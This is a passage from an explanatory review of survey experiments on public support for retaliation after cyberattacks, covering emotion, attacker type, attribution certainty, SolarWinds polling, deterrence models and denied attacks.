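Even these modest figures assume that anger causes support for retaliation, and the experiment didn't randomize anger. Random assignment balances the groups, but within a group, people who become angry may differ from people who don't in many other ways. Nationalists, for example, may get angrier at an attack and also be keener on missile strikes, without either feeling causing the other. *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (Imai, Keele and colleagues, 2011) explains this problem and describes the method that Shandler and colleagues used.

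The method therefore relies on sequential ignorability, the assumption that the mediator is as good as random once the analyst accounts for the treatment and for traits measured before it. Researchers cannot check this from the data, because it concerns variables they did not measure. *Representation Learning for Semiparametric Causal Mediation Analysis under No Essential Heterogeneity* (2026) notes that trials designed only to estimate an overall effect often lack the measurements the assumption requires.

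The indirect effect also depends on a quantity that can't be observed. It compares a person's support after the clip with the support she would have shown if she had watched the same clip but stayed as calm as she would have been without it. No experiment can put one person in both conditions. Imai and colleagues constructed a population in which a treatment increases the mediator on average, and the mediator increases the outcome on average, yet the effect through the mediator is negative. Here, that could happen if the clips mostly angered people whom anger makes cautious, while the people whom anger makes warlike were already angry or stayed calm. This possibility is contrived, but it shows that two positive averages don't guarantee a positive indirect effect.

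Shandler and colleagues ran a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unmeasured trait would have to be to wipe out the result, and they judged the required strength implausible. This makes it less likely that traits people had before the experiment, such as nationalism, explain the result, but it doesn't address reactions to the clip itself. A viewer might judge the attack an outrage, and that judgement could produce both her anger and her wish for revenge. Question order could matter too. The retaliation questions came straight after the clip, and if the anger questions followed them, thinking about missile strikes may have made some people angrier.

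Many political scientists avoid the method for these reasons and only check whether a treatment changes the supposed mediator. Of 161 recent articles that tested mechanisms, only 16 used a formal mediation analysis, according to *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (Blackwell, Ma and Opacic 2024). The paper shows that the simpler check cannot establish a mechanism either, and that it can rule one out only with the further assumption that the treatment never moves the mediator in opposite directions for different people. The railway clips raised both anger and anxiety, but these increases do not show what drove support for retaliation.

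A better test is to change people's anger directly. *Terrified or Enraged?* reports an experiment in which 5,499 Americans saw news about different kinds of terrorist attack and were encouraged to feel particular emotions. Inducing anger raised both support for retaliation and the wish to punish. Anger was also the dominant emotion in social media posts after sixteen real attacks in the United States. The experiment is stronger evidence that anger matters, although encouraging people to feel angry may change more than their anger, and the study is about terrorism in general.

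Fear also raised support for retaliation in that experiment, though it did not increase the wish to punish. This casts doubt on some advice from Shandler and colleagues, who suggest that governments that want to retaliate should emphasize public anger, while those that want restraint should address people's fear and anxiety instead. A leader who followed the advice on restraint after a deadly cyberattack might find the public less vengeful but no less willing to strike back.

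## Which retaliation people choose, and against whom

People who want to retaliate for a cyberattack may favor economic sanctions, a cyberattack of their own or a bombing raid, and their choice may depend on who attacked. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment in which Americans judged cyberattacks. They preferred to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack, but became willing to escalate as deaths and economic damage increased.

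### What moves people toward a harsher response

Leal and Musgrave varied the deaths and financial losses an attack caused, and whether the attacker was a state agency, a terrorist group, a civilian hacker or an individual. They also varied the motive, the target (such as a business, a hospital or the military), and whether the attack was domestic or international. The harm and the type of attacker strongly affected the response people wanted. The motive and the target mattered less, according to The World.

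It seems odd that the target mattered so little, since most people would be more outraged by an attack on a hospital than on a business. A likely explanation is that the experiment gave the number of casualties separately. People who hear that hackers have shut down a hospital imagine patients dying, but the word "hospital" adds much less if they already know how many people died. The public might therefore react strongly to a real attack on a hospital in the first days, before anyone has counted the victims.

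Leal and Musgrave also asked how severe people thought the attacks were, and found the curve described earlier, in which support for harsher options rises with perceived severity without a sharp threshold. This curve makes the average effects from a conjoint experiment harder to use. Suppose support for airstrikes is 3% for an attack that people rate 2 out of 10 for severity, 5% for a 4, 20% for a 6 and 45% for an 8. (These numbers are invented, and the real curve may bend differently.) A feature that adds two points of severity would raise support by 2 percentage points for an attack rated 2, but by 25 for one rated 6. The average effect would fall somewhere in between, and could badly understate the feature's effect in a catastrophe.

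The people Leal and Musgrave surveyed were willing to retaliate in kind. That fits the firebreak explanation better than the survey by Kreps and Schneider does, since Marks reports that its respondents often rejected even digital retaliation. But people supported going beyond in-kind retaliation when an attack caused enough deaths or damage, so any firebreak here holds only below some level of harm.

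Polling by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs similarly found that Americans support most kinds of retaliation for a cyberattack short of conventional war. Kreps and Das found far more support for sanctions than for airstrikes, so many of these supporters would probably be satisfied with sanctions. People could therefore prefer cyber to physical retaliation and still prefer sanctions to both.

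### Billions of dollars and several deaths

Attacks that cost billions of dollars drew about the same demands for retaliation as attacks that killed several people, a result that surprised the journalist who summarised the study for The World.

It also seems to conflict with the experiment by Kreps and Das, in which far fewer people wanted airstrikes after bank thefts of billions of dollars than after nuclear meltdowns, but the difference in death tolls may explain this. The meltdowns killed hundreds or thousands of people, not several, and Leal and Musgrave also found that large numbers of deaths drew the harshest demands. People could easily consider the loss of billions of dollars as serious as five deaths but much less serious than five hundred.

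The surveys also measured different things. An attack that costs billions may shift people's preferred response from sanctions to a cyberattack without making them support airstrikes. That shift would count as harsher retaliation on a scale covering all the options, but would not show up in a question about airstrikes.

The two particular descriptions had similar effects, but that doesn't establish an exchange rate between money and lives. Because the relationship is curved, doubling the losses may not have the same effect as doubling the deaths. "Billions of dollars" is also vague. Few people have a clear sense of what $3 billion means to a country the size of the United States, and respondents may have read the phrase simply as "a disaster".

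The result suggests that a bloodless attack much larger than the railway thefts Shandler and colleagues studied might draw a response comparable to the one the fatal derailment drew.

### States, terrorists and lone hackers

Leal and Musgrave found that people wanted harsher retaliation against terrorist groups and state agencies than against individuals and civilian hackers. People may think a state or a terrorist group is more likely to attack again, or that it meant to do more harm. They may also see a state's attack as an insult to the whole country.

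The difference may also arise because different responses suit different attackers. A government can impose sanctions on a state or bomb a terrorist camp, but it would normally arrest a lone hacker. Someone who opposes harsh retaliation against an individual may still want a long prison sentence and think the attack was just as serious.

The results for attacks by Americans are harder to interpret. Leal and Musgrave wrote that the pressure for a harsher response was stronger "if the aggressor is a US citizen", but also that people judged domestic and international attacks in broadly similar ways. Both can be true if people want citizens punished more harshly, perhaps because they see the attack as a betrayal, while deaths and damage raise their demands by similar amounts for both kinds of attack.

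People also distinguish between states. Jardine and colleagues found that when the evidence was uncertain, Americans gave an ally suspected of an attack more benefit of the doubt than a rival. An average over all state attackers can therefore hide a difference in how people respond to allies and rivals, which matters because governments rarely suspect the two equally.

If the public is less willing to retaliate against civilian hackers than against state agencies, a state has a reason to use hackers who appear to be acting alone. How well this works depends on whether people believe the hackers are independent. Leal and Musgrave's experiment stated the attacker's identity as fact, so the lower support for retaliation applies to hackers whom people believe to be independent. Researchers have tested attacks by proxies separately, on military cadets.

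### When people can choose to de-escalate

In another American survey experiment, with 800 Mechanical Turk workers, about 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation and 18% chose an offensive one, according to The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018). The researchers ran the survey alongside games in which players acted as decision-makers in a crisis.

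These results can be reconciled with Leal and Musgrave's finding that Americans prefer to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack. Someone may prefer a cyberattack to an airstrike if the country is going to retaliate, but prefer negotiations to either. Which response appears most popular depends a good deal on whether the survey offers a way to de-escalate, and on how much damage the first attack did.

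### Cyber weapons as a way to strike back

Every attack in Leal and Musgrave's experiment was a cyberattack, so the results can't show why people chose to retaliate with cyberattacks. They may believe that a response should match the attack, or they may prefer cyber weapons in general, in which case they would also choose them after a bombing.

An experiment that includes both cyber and physical attacks can distinguish between these explanations. In *A fragile public preference for cyber strikes*, Shandler, Gross and Canetti (2021) showed people in the United States, Britain and Israel television reports of different terrorist attacks, then compared their support for cyber and conventional military strikes. They describe a clear preference for cyber strikes in all three countries, but it disappeared among people who had watched a report of a lethal cyberattack.

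The people who had just seen a deadly cyberattack were the group without a preference for answering with one, though they should have had the strongest preference if people wanted to match the attack. The better explanation is that people like cyber weapons because they think they are relatively harmless. In a second experiment, Shandler and colleagues found that seeing a destructive cyberattack weakened the belief that cyber weapons are less lethal, and they concluded that this was why the weapons lost their appeal. The evidence that seeing the attack changed this belief is good, because the researchers randomly assigned what people saw. It's less certain that the belief caused the change in preference, for the same reasons that made it hard to tell whether anger caused support for retaliation.

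This study probably isn't independent evidence, though. Its two experiments had 2,585 respondents, exactly as many as the main railway experiment (1,848) and its follow-up (737) combined, and the same researchers ran both studies in the same three countries. They almost certainly analysed the same answers twice, first averaging support for cyber and missile strikes and then comparing the two.

If so, we can combine the two sets of results. After the lethal cyberattack, the four kinds of strike averaged 3.26 on the six-point scale. Since people no longer preferred cyber strikes to missile strikes, both must have scored about 3.26. After the non-lethal cyberattack, the average was 3.02, and cyber strikes were presumably still ahead, so missile strikes must have scored less than 3.02. Support for missile strikes was therefore at least 0.24 points higher after the lethal attack. Support for cyber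 strikes was lower after the lethal attack only if they led missile strikes by more than about half a point after the non-lethal one.

So the preference for cyber strikes seems to have disappeared at least partly because people became more willing to fire missiles. Kreps and Das similarly found that deaths raised support for airstrikes but did not change support for a retaliatory cyberattack. This shift also explains why Shandler and colleagues warned that the fragile preference could encourage military escalation in the short term. As long as cyberattacks kill no one, people have a milder weapon they are willing to use, but they may stop seeing it as milder when a crisis turns deadly.

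Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) provide separate evidence on how much people like cyber weapons in *Too brutal for war*, which reports the conjoint experiment on military strikes mentioned earlier. In January 2023, they asked 1,046 American adults to imagine that Japan, a US ally, was in a conflict with China and Russia in the East China Sea. Respondents then rated possible American strikes on a factory that made weapons for one of the two adversaries. The strikes varied in target country, weapon, chance of success (65% or 95%) and number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Each person judged 20 of the 72 possible strikes, in pairs.

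Approval ran from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 5 (strongly approve). Each figure below is the average change in approval when one feature changes.

| Change in the proposed strike | Change in approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional weapons | +0.06 |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional weapons | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional weapons | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional weapons | −0.76 |
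| Nuclear instead of conventional weapons | −0.91 |
| 95% instead of 65% chance of success | +0.18 |
| "Many" instead of "some" deaths | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

Cyber weapons ranked first, but their advantage over conventional weapons narrowly missed statistical significance on this measure (95% interval about −0.01 to +0.13). Going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount" made about nine times as much difference. On average, people neither approved nor disapproved of cyber strikes.

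Allison and colleagues also checked whether the weapon mattered more at some levels of harm than at others. When a strike would kill only "some" people, cyber weapons had a statistically significant advantage of 0.165 points. When it would kill "many" people or "a massive amount", the advantage fell to about 0.01. Americans seem to treat a cyber weapon much like a bomb once it kills many people. The difference between these levels is not quite significant, but Shandler and colleagues found the same pattern with different people and a different kind of question.

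The usual explanation for the preference for cyber operations is that people expect them to be less escalatory. Allison and colleagues found little sign that fear of retaliation drove people's views of weapons in general. Their respondents approved of conventional strikes much more than chemical strikes, even though nearly equal shares expected a significant counterattack (87.1% for conventional and 87.6% for chemical). That comparison doesn't include cyber weapons, so fear of escalation could still explain some of their small advantage.

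These strikes were not retaliation for an attack on the United States, and Allison and colleagues acknowledged that people might care more about effectiveness after an attack on American territory. That could reduce support for cyber strikes. The experiment told people each strike's chance of destroying the factory, so a cyber strike could be presented as equally reliable as a bombing raid. In a real crisis, people might doubt that malware could destroy a factory.

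According to *Cyber conflict & domestic audience costs* (2026), people regard even inconsequential cyberattacks as forceful enough to fulfil a leader's threat of force, so a government may not need to do much damage to satisfy its own public.

### What Americans wanted after SolarWinds

Most of these experiments ask about imaginary attacks. The SolarWinds hack allows a check against a real case, although this report classes it as espionage rather than a cyberattack. Russian operatives exploited SolarWinds software to steal information from the Pentagon, the Treasury, nuclear laboratories and large corporations. The operation had been under way since at least March 2020 but did not become public until December.

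*American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, published in The National Interest, reports a poll of 2,500 Americans taken shortly after the hack. When asked which response they would most prefer, 42% chose sanctions and 42% chose an offensive response, either cyber or physical. Democrats (46%) and Republicans (43%) were about equally likely to want an offensive response, and independents were less likely to want one.

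| Preferred response | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber or physical operation against Russia | 42% | 59% | 40% |
| Sanctions | 42% | 32% | 50% |
| Denunciation or no action | 15% | 8% | 12% |

The published figures are inconsistent. The share who wanted only a denunciation or no action can't be 15% overall if it was 8% among men and 12% among women. If the sample had about as many men as women, the figures by sex would put support for an offensive response at about 50%, not the reported 42%. The article doesn't explain the discrepancy, so a safer estimate is that between two-fifths and half of Americans wanted an offensive response.

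A quarter of men and 13% of women wanted a physical attack on Russia, a nuclear power. Even the lower figure is high for a spying operation that, as far as anyone knew, had not killed anyone or broken anything. Support may have been high because political leaders described the hack in warlike terms. Joe Biden, then president-elect, called it a cyberattack, and Senator Mitt Romney called it an invasion, although most scholars regarded it as ordinary intelligence gathering. President Trump played it down.

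The researchers compared these answers with a question about an imaginary "physical, in-person attack" in which people backed by Russia stole large amounts of personal information. More than two-thirds of Americans wanted an offensive response to the physical attack. The gap is roughly 25 points, or closer to 17 if the figures by sex are right. The 25-point estimate is almost twice the cyber discount that Kreps and Schneider found.

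The method of theft may not explain the whole gap, because the two events differed in other ways. The real one had gone undetected for months, and Russia had denied it. The imaginary one used the word "attack", put intruders on American soil, and involved the theft of personal information, which may feel more threatening to respondents than the theft of government files. Even so, the gap is in the direction that Kreps and Schneider's results would predict, which suggests that people's leniency toward cyber operations isn't only a product of fictional scenarios.

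Only 48% of respondents had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about the hack. Of these, 39% wanted a cyber response, compared with 27% of people who had seen less. News coverage may have made people more willing to retaliate, but people who follow the news about Russian hacking may already have been more hawkish.

The poll is compatible with Leal and Musgrave's finding that people prefer to respond in kind, because it's unclear what an in-kind response to SolarWinds would be. The closest match would be spying on Russia, which the United States presumably did already. A cyberattack that shut down Russian computers would go further than the hack did, and the researchers' category of a "cyber-based response" could include either spying or such an attack.

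## Doubt about the attacker and delay in finding the attack

Americans may have reacted more mildly to the SolarWinds hack partly because it took a long time to discover and Russia denied it, but a poll about one real event can't measure how much either factor mattered. Hedgecock and Sukin ran an experiment that varied doubt about the attacker and delay in finding the attack separately from the method of attack.

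### What a government may not know

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky 2020) distinguishes several mistakes that a government can make about an attack, including detection failure and misidentification. In a detection failure, the government doesn't notice the attack. While the Stuxnet worm was wrecking centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs for more than a year, until European researchers found the worm. In a misidentification, the government blames the wrong party. In 1998 the Pentagon traced intrusions into military networks to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq, and sent a strike team there before learning that the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

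Some suspected attacks are false alarms. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russians seemed to be breaking into its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) mentions a supposed cyberattack on a Florida water plant that turned out to be an employee's mistake.

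Doubt and delay don't always occur together. A government may notice an attack within minutes and never learn who did it, or find malware a year late and recognise its author at once. Delay can also occur both before anyone notices the attack and before anyone names the attacker. People usually discover an attack sooner when it causes an explosion, but the Iranians could see their centrifuges breaking and still didn't know they were under attack.

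The public may be less certain than its government about who carried out an attack. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, point out that victims of cyberattacks often can't publish their evidence because it would expose an unrepaired weakness or a secret method of detection. Schulzke, in *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty*, complains that researchers have mostly treated attribution as a technical problem for security professionals and politicians, when the difficulty of attribution also makes attacks harder for the public to understand.

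### Four features in one experiment

Hedgecock and Sukin measured public support for retaliation after a hypothetical attack, varying the means (cyber or physical), the effects, and the certainty and timing of the attribution. They therefore gave respondents the information about doubt and delay that those in Kreps and Schneider's equal-damage survey had to guess.

Covertness affected support for retaliation the most. People were less willing to retaliate when it was uncertain who was responsible and when the attack took a long time to discover. The same was true for physical attacks that were similarly covert. Support was high whether the damage was small or large, with no detectable difference between the two.

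The finding about physical attacks is the most informative of these because a theory about cyber weapons can't explain it. The invented figures below show what support for retaliation would be under three possible explanations of what people care about.

| Attack in the scenario | Only the method matters | Only covertness matters | Both matter, covertness more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, attacker known at once | 60% | 60% | 60% |
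| Cyber, attacker known at once | 47% | 60% | 56% |
| Physical, found late, attacker in doubt | 60% | 47% | 51% |
| Cyber, found late, attacker in doubt | 47% | 47% | 47% |

A survey that doesn't specify whether an attack was covert may in effect compare the top row with the bottom row, because people picture an overt attack when they read "airstrike" and a covert one when they read "cyberattack". That comparison would show a 13-point gap under all three accounts, which differ only in the two middle rows. Hedgecock and Sukin found that covertness also lowers support for retaliation after physical attacks, which rules out the account in which only the method matters.

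Their finding leaves the other two accounts open. They concluded that covertness has the largest effect, but the method of attack could still have a smaller one. In their 2026 article, they cite the earlier study to support the point that the public may demand similar responses to cyber and physical attacks. This suggests they think little of the discount remains once people have the same information about both. But similar responses can still differ slightly, and a gap of 4 points, like the one in the right-hand column, would be easy to miss.

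Doubt and delay may also reduce support for retaliation by different amounts for the two kinds of attack. Respondents might, for example, tolerate more uncertainty about a cyberattack because they expect it. Ruling out such a difference would take a much larger sample than showing that both reductions exist.

### How much of the cyber discount is left

Kreps and Schneider measured a 13-point discount, but the part of it that comes from covertness depends on how many respondents in each group pictured a hidden attacker and how much that lowered their support. Suppose 80% of those who read about the cyberattack pictured one, against 20% of those who read about the conventional attack, a difference of 60 percentage points. If a hidden attacker lowers support by an average of 15 points, covertness accounts for 60% of 15, or 9 points, and the method of attack for the other 4. If a hidden attacker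 lowers support by only 5 points, covertness accounts for 3 points and the method for 10.

Nobody measured what those respondents imagined, so these figures are inconclusive. They show that covertness could explain most of the discount even if some people pictured a known cyberattacker and others an unidentified bomber.

If so, the discount should depend on the evidence of who attacked rather than on the weapon. Saboteurs who burn down a transformer station at night and leave no trace would benefit from it, while a state would lose most of it if investigators traced its malware back to it within hours. Most cyberattacks would still draw a weaker demand for retaliation than most bombings, because attackers who use malware are usually harder to identify.

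The firebreak argument predicts that people who refuse to be the first to use bombs will refuse even when they know exactly who sent the malware and learned of it the same day. The covertness explanation doesn't predict this. A small effect of the attack method that remains when covertness is held fixed would fit the firebreak argument, but it would also fit the belief that malware does unintended damage, or that airstrikes are useless against hackers. Holding covertness fixed removes it as an explanation for the discount but doesn't distinguish among the others.

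### High support whatever the scale

Hedgecock and Sukin's result on scale is harder to accept than their result on covertness. Kreps and Das found that deaths made people want harsher responses, and so did Leal and Musgrave. Hedgecock and Sukin acknowledge in their literature review that scale seemed to matter in earlier surveys, which found support for retaliation after cyberattacks with casualties but a preference for restraint after election interference.

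Experiments may find no effect of scale on support for retaliation partly because support is high at every level of damage. If most people already favour retaliation for a minor attack, a major attack can add few supporters. This may have happened with support for sanctions in the experiment by Kreps and Das. Scale could still have a large effect on how severe a response people want.

The range of damage in the scenarios also matters, since in Kreps and Das's experiment the number of victims made much less difference than whether anyone died. Hedgecock and Sukin's finding is evidence against the effects-based view as a complete theory of public opinion, but "no evidence" of an effect in one set of scenarios is weak support for the idea that people don't care how many die.

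### Why delay would matter

Doubt about the attacker has an obvious connection with restraint, since people don't want to retaliate against the wrong country. The connection between delay and restraint is less obvious. If malware destroys a power plant, the damage and the attacker's guilt are the same whether it happened yesterday or last spring.

Baliga and colleagues argue that by retaliating, a state can disrupt an ongoing attack, build a reputation that discourages later attacks, or satisfy a desire for revenge. An attack discovered late is usually over, so retaliation can't disrupt it. People may also want revenge less if their anger has cooled or if no single shocking day provoked it. Late discovery does much less to reduce the value of a reputation for retaliating. Timing should therefore matter more to people who mainly want to stop or punish the attack than to people who mainly want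 to deter later ones. Hedgecock and Sukin find that late discovery lowers support, which suggests that many people aren't thinking only about deterrence.

Delay may also lower support by making people doubt who the attacker was. If a government takes eight months to name a culprit, people might suspect that the evidence was thin, even if the scenario tells them that officials are confident. Varying certainty and timing separately reduces this problem, but respondents can still disbelieve the scenario. A months-long intrusion could also make people angrier because it looks more calculated, but on average this evidently didn't outweigh the effects that lower support.

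### How sure people need to be

In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler asked how much doubt about the attacker the public will accept. They propose a certainty threshold that can differ between diplomatic, economic and military responses.

A hypothetical voter will support a formal protest once the government is 40% sure who the attacker is, sanctions at 60% and airstrikes at 90%. A week after a cyberattack, officials say they are 55% sure that China did it, so she supports a protest but not sanctions. Investigators then find more evidence, and the figure rises to 65%. She now supports sanctions, although her view of China and of the damage hasn't changed. A further, larger rise to 85% doesn't change her position because it is still below her threshold for airstrikes. At 92%, she accepts airstrikes.

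Harsher responses would need more certainty because a mistake does more harm. A government can withdraw a protest or lift sanctions, but it can't undo an airstrike. In the model that Baliga and colleagues use, a state gains something by punishing a guilty attacker and loses something by punishing an innocent party, so it should retaliate only when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. If the probability of guilt is *p*, the gain from a correct response is *b* and the loss from a mistaken one is *c*, then *p* × *b* must be greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means *p* must be greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*). If the loss is one and a half times the gain, the threshold is 60%. If the loss is nine times the gain, which is plausible for airstrikes that kill people in the wrong country, the threshold is 90%.

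Jardine and colleagues tested the idea on 2,025 Americans with a discrete-choice experiment, a relative of the conjoint design in which people choose between options whose features vary. Georgia Tech describes a typical question in which intelligence sources were 70% certain that China had carried out a cyberattack on the United States in one scenario, and 40% certain that the United Kingdom had in the other. Each scenario also gave a proposed form of retaliation and the chance that the conflict would escalate. Respondents said whether they wanted to retaliate and, if so, against whom. Stating the chance of escalation is useful because people might otherwise assume that retaliating against China is more dangerous, which could affect their answers about certainty.

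Support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker fell. The researchers put the threshold at about 60% certainty, although it varied with the suspect's identity. That is slightly more than "more likely than not" and far less than a criminal court would require. The figure combines answers about several suspects and several means of retaliation, so it shouldn't be used as the threshold for a bombing campaign. If the formula above describes how people think, the threshold should be higher for military action and lower for a diplomatic protest.

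People differ in how sure they need the government to be about the attacker before they support sanctions, so public support rises gradually as the evidence improves. Suppose these thresholds form a bell curve centred on 60%, with about two-thirds of them between 45% and 75%. About 25% of the public would then support sanctions when the government is 50% sure, 75% when it is 70% sure and 91% when it is 80% sure. Evidence that raises the government's certainty from 50% to 70% would therefore add 50 points of support, while evidence that raises it from 80% to 100% would add fewer than 10.

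Kreps and Das found no appreciable difference between "probably" and "almost certainly", and their own suggestion, that people couldn't tell the phrases apart, remains the better explanation. The alternative is that most people had already passed their threshold at "probably", if they took it to mean about 75%. But the bell curve above would still predict a rise of about 15 points from "probably" to "almost certainly", and Kreps and Das had enough respondents to detect that. Percentages are easier to compare, which helps the researchers, but it also limits how far their 60% figure applies to real governments, because officials who accuse another country usually do so in words.

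The respondents judged only cyberattacks, so the 60% threshold may not apply to bombings, though Hedgecock and Sukin's results suggest that doubt would also restrain people after a bombing.

### Rivals and allies at the same level of certainty

Americans who were told that the government was 50% sure of China's guilt leaned more toward retaliation than those told the same about England. Jardine and colleagues attribute this to a mental shortcut in which people facing ambiguity rely on what they already believe about the suspected country. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival made more difference among Republicans than among Democrats.

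People could reach this result in two ways. Some may treat the intelligence agencies' 50% as one piece of evidence and combine it with their own suspicions. If a voter initially thinks China is three times as likely to be guilty as innocent, and takes the 50% as neutral evidence, she remains 75% sure that China is guilty. If she initially thinks England is three times as likely to be innocent as guilty, she ends up 25% sure that England is guilty. This would usually be a mistake, because analysts have presumably already considered which countries tend to attack the United States, so she would be counting the same suspicion twice.

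Other people may accept the 50% and still treat the two countries differently because they think a mistake about England would be more harmful. Sanctions on an innocent England would damage an alliance, while China already has many grievances and would gain one more. By the formula above, a voter who thinks a mistake about England is three times as bad as a correct response is good needs to be 75% sure. If she thinks a mistake about China is only as bad as a correct response is good, she needs to be 50% sure. Her higher standard for England would then be reasonable, and telling her more about the evidence wouldn't remove it.

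An attacker can exploit a public that is quick to blame rivals by imitating one of those rivals. American authorities say that Russia's military intelligence agency attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang through North Korean internet addresses, and Russian hackers have used Iranian tools against organisations in the Middle East. Baliga and colleagues show mathematically that, other things being equal, a false-flag attacker should prefer to imitate an aggressive state, because investigators already suspect it. By the same reasoning, even when states don't disguise their attacks, one state attacking more often makes the others look less suspicious, so they face less retaliation and have more reason to attack.

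All 2,025 respondents were American, so their goodwill toward England and suspicion of China reflect American alliances. Chinese respondents might well feel the opposite.

### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues show that better evidence about who launched an attack can sometimes make attacks more likely. Suppose American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. When they find it in an attack, they know North Korea was responsible, but when an apparent North Korean attack lacks it, they have a new reason for doubt, because a real one would probably have contained it. The United States then stops retaliating in some cases where it would have before, and North Korea attacks more often because it expects to escape punishment. The same could happen if the public needs about 60% certainty to support retaliation and the government follows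 public opinion. Raising a case from 90% certain to 100% would gain little support, but lowering another from 65% to 55% could lose a majority.

The paper's example can be illustrated with 1,200 occasions on which North Korea could attack. The United States retaliates only if an alarm is at least 50% likely to be real. At first, an alarm goes off for three-quarters of attacks and for a quarter of the occasions without an attack. Once investigators know about the snippet, half of all attacks set off an ordinary alarm, a quarter reveal the snippet and a quarter still go unnoticed.

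| Per 1,200 occasions | Before the discovery | After it, if attacks stayed the same | After North Korea adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| Attacks that reveal the snippet | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| Attacks that set off an ordinary alarm | 225 | 150 | 200 |
| False alarms | 225 | 225 | 200 |
| Chance that an ordinary alarm is real | 50% | 40% | 50% |

In the middle column, an ordinary alarm is too doubtful to justify retaliation, so the United States punishes only the one in four attacks that reveal the snippet. In this example, an attack is worthwhile for North Korea if it raises the risk of retaliation by less than one-third, so North Korea attacks more often. As attacks become more common, alarms become more likely to be real. When that likelihood is back to 50%, the United States is again willing to retaliate after some ordinary alarms. By then North Korea attacks on one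 occasion in three instead of one in four.

The argument depends on the attacker knowing what the defender can detect. An improvement that the United States kept secret could only help it. Many improvements the attacker knows about also help, including any that reduces false alarms or detects previously missed attacks and traces them to the right culprit. Improvements can backfire when they add certainty about attacks that already draw retaliation, or detect more attacks without showing who launched them.

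A government could also avoid the problem by committing in advance to retaliate after particular alarms, even when it would later prefer not to. Public opinion makes that harder. Jardine and colleagues estimate that the public wants about 60% certainty before retaliating, and more if the suspect is an ally, so a president who had promised to act at 50% would be acting on less certainty than the public wants.

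Milder responses can also weaken deterrence. In the model, adding a less destructive weapon to the arsenal sometimes encourages attackers, because a government unsure who attacked will use it in cases where it would otherwise have used something stronger. A government faces a similar temptation with the voter who accepts a protest at 40% certainty, sanctions at 60% and airstrikes only at 90%. If the evidence is 70% certain, the government can satisfy her with sanctions, so an attacker who can keep the evidence at that level has little reason to fear anything worse.

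## Attacks that the evident attacker denies

In Hedgecock and Sukin's experiment, respondents had only a brief government statement about who was responsible, and the accused state made no reply. In real cases, the public often has more evidence, and the accused state denies responsibility. When soldiers without insignia began fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2014, the Ukrainian government released photographs linking them to Russia, but Moscow denied for over a year that it had sent them.

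Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, call an operation nominally covert when the attacker denies it despite public evidence of its responsibility. They tested whether such a denial lowers the public's demand for escalation. Real cases can't answer this question, partly because the victim's government chooses how much evidence to release.

### Why an unconvincing denial might work

One possible reason is reputation. People may want their country to retaliate because they fear that it will otherwise look weak and invite more attacks. An attacker who openly claims an attack seems to be daring the victim to respond, while one who denies it seems to want to avoid a public contest and lets the victim's government pretend not to know who did it. Bloch and McManus compare this to a professor who forbids outside reading in class. She can ignore a student looking at a phone, because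 she can pretend not to have noticed, but it is harder to ignore one who holds up a newspaper.

A denial may also make the attack less insulting. People feel humiliated when they think someone meant to humiliate them, and an attacker who bothers to deny an attack shows the victim some respect. Bloch and McManus argue that even a transparent lie need not insult people's intelligence, because anyone sharp enough to see through it will probably understand that it has a purpose other than fooling them.

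The third mechanism is uncertainty. People who distrust their government and the news media, dislike war, or like the accused country may believe the denial or at least become less sure whom to punish.

How the victim can respond depends on which of these mechanisms is at work. A government can reduce doubt by publishing evidence, but evidence does little about reputation or insult, which can affect people who already know the denial is false. If denials work through reputation, they would be most useful against countries with many alliances to protect, and if they work through doubt, against countries whose citizens distrust their own institutions.

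### Two sunken tankers

In all three experiments, Americans read a short fictional news report, set some months in the future, in which ships attacked US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sank two. About half then read that the attacker's foreign minister had claimed responsibility, and the rest read that he had denied any involvement. Bloch and McManus preregistered the experiments, filing their hypotheses and main analyses in advance.

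The attacker was Iran in the first experiment and Qatar, which has friendlier relations with the United States, in the second. The evidence in both was thin, since independent observers said only that the ships looked Iranian or Qatari. The third experiment used Iran again and added testimony from sailors, satellite images, foreign intelligence and press investigations. Bloch and McManus thought this was more evidence than the public usually gets.

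Respondents rated four responses: public condemnation, sanctions, airstrikes on a military base, and declaring war and invading. Bloch and McManus averaged the ratings into an index from 0 to 100.

| Attacker and evidence | Respondents | Index after a claim | Index after a denial | Adjusted effect of denial (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, observers only | 954 | 62 | 48 | −13.7 (−16.3 to −11.2) |
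| Qatar, observers only | 477 | 64 | 42 | −20.4 (−24.4 to −16.4) |
| Iran, extensive evidence | 492 | 68 | 64 | −3.0 (−6.4 to +0.4) |

The effects in the last column come from the *Appendix to Denying the Obvious* and adjust for respondents' traits, such as hawkishness and trust in the news. The intervals are calculated from its standard errors. The two index columns are approximations calculated from each experiment's overall average and the unadjusted effect, which is slightly larger than the adjusted one.

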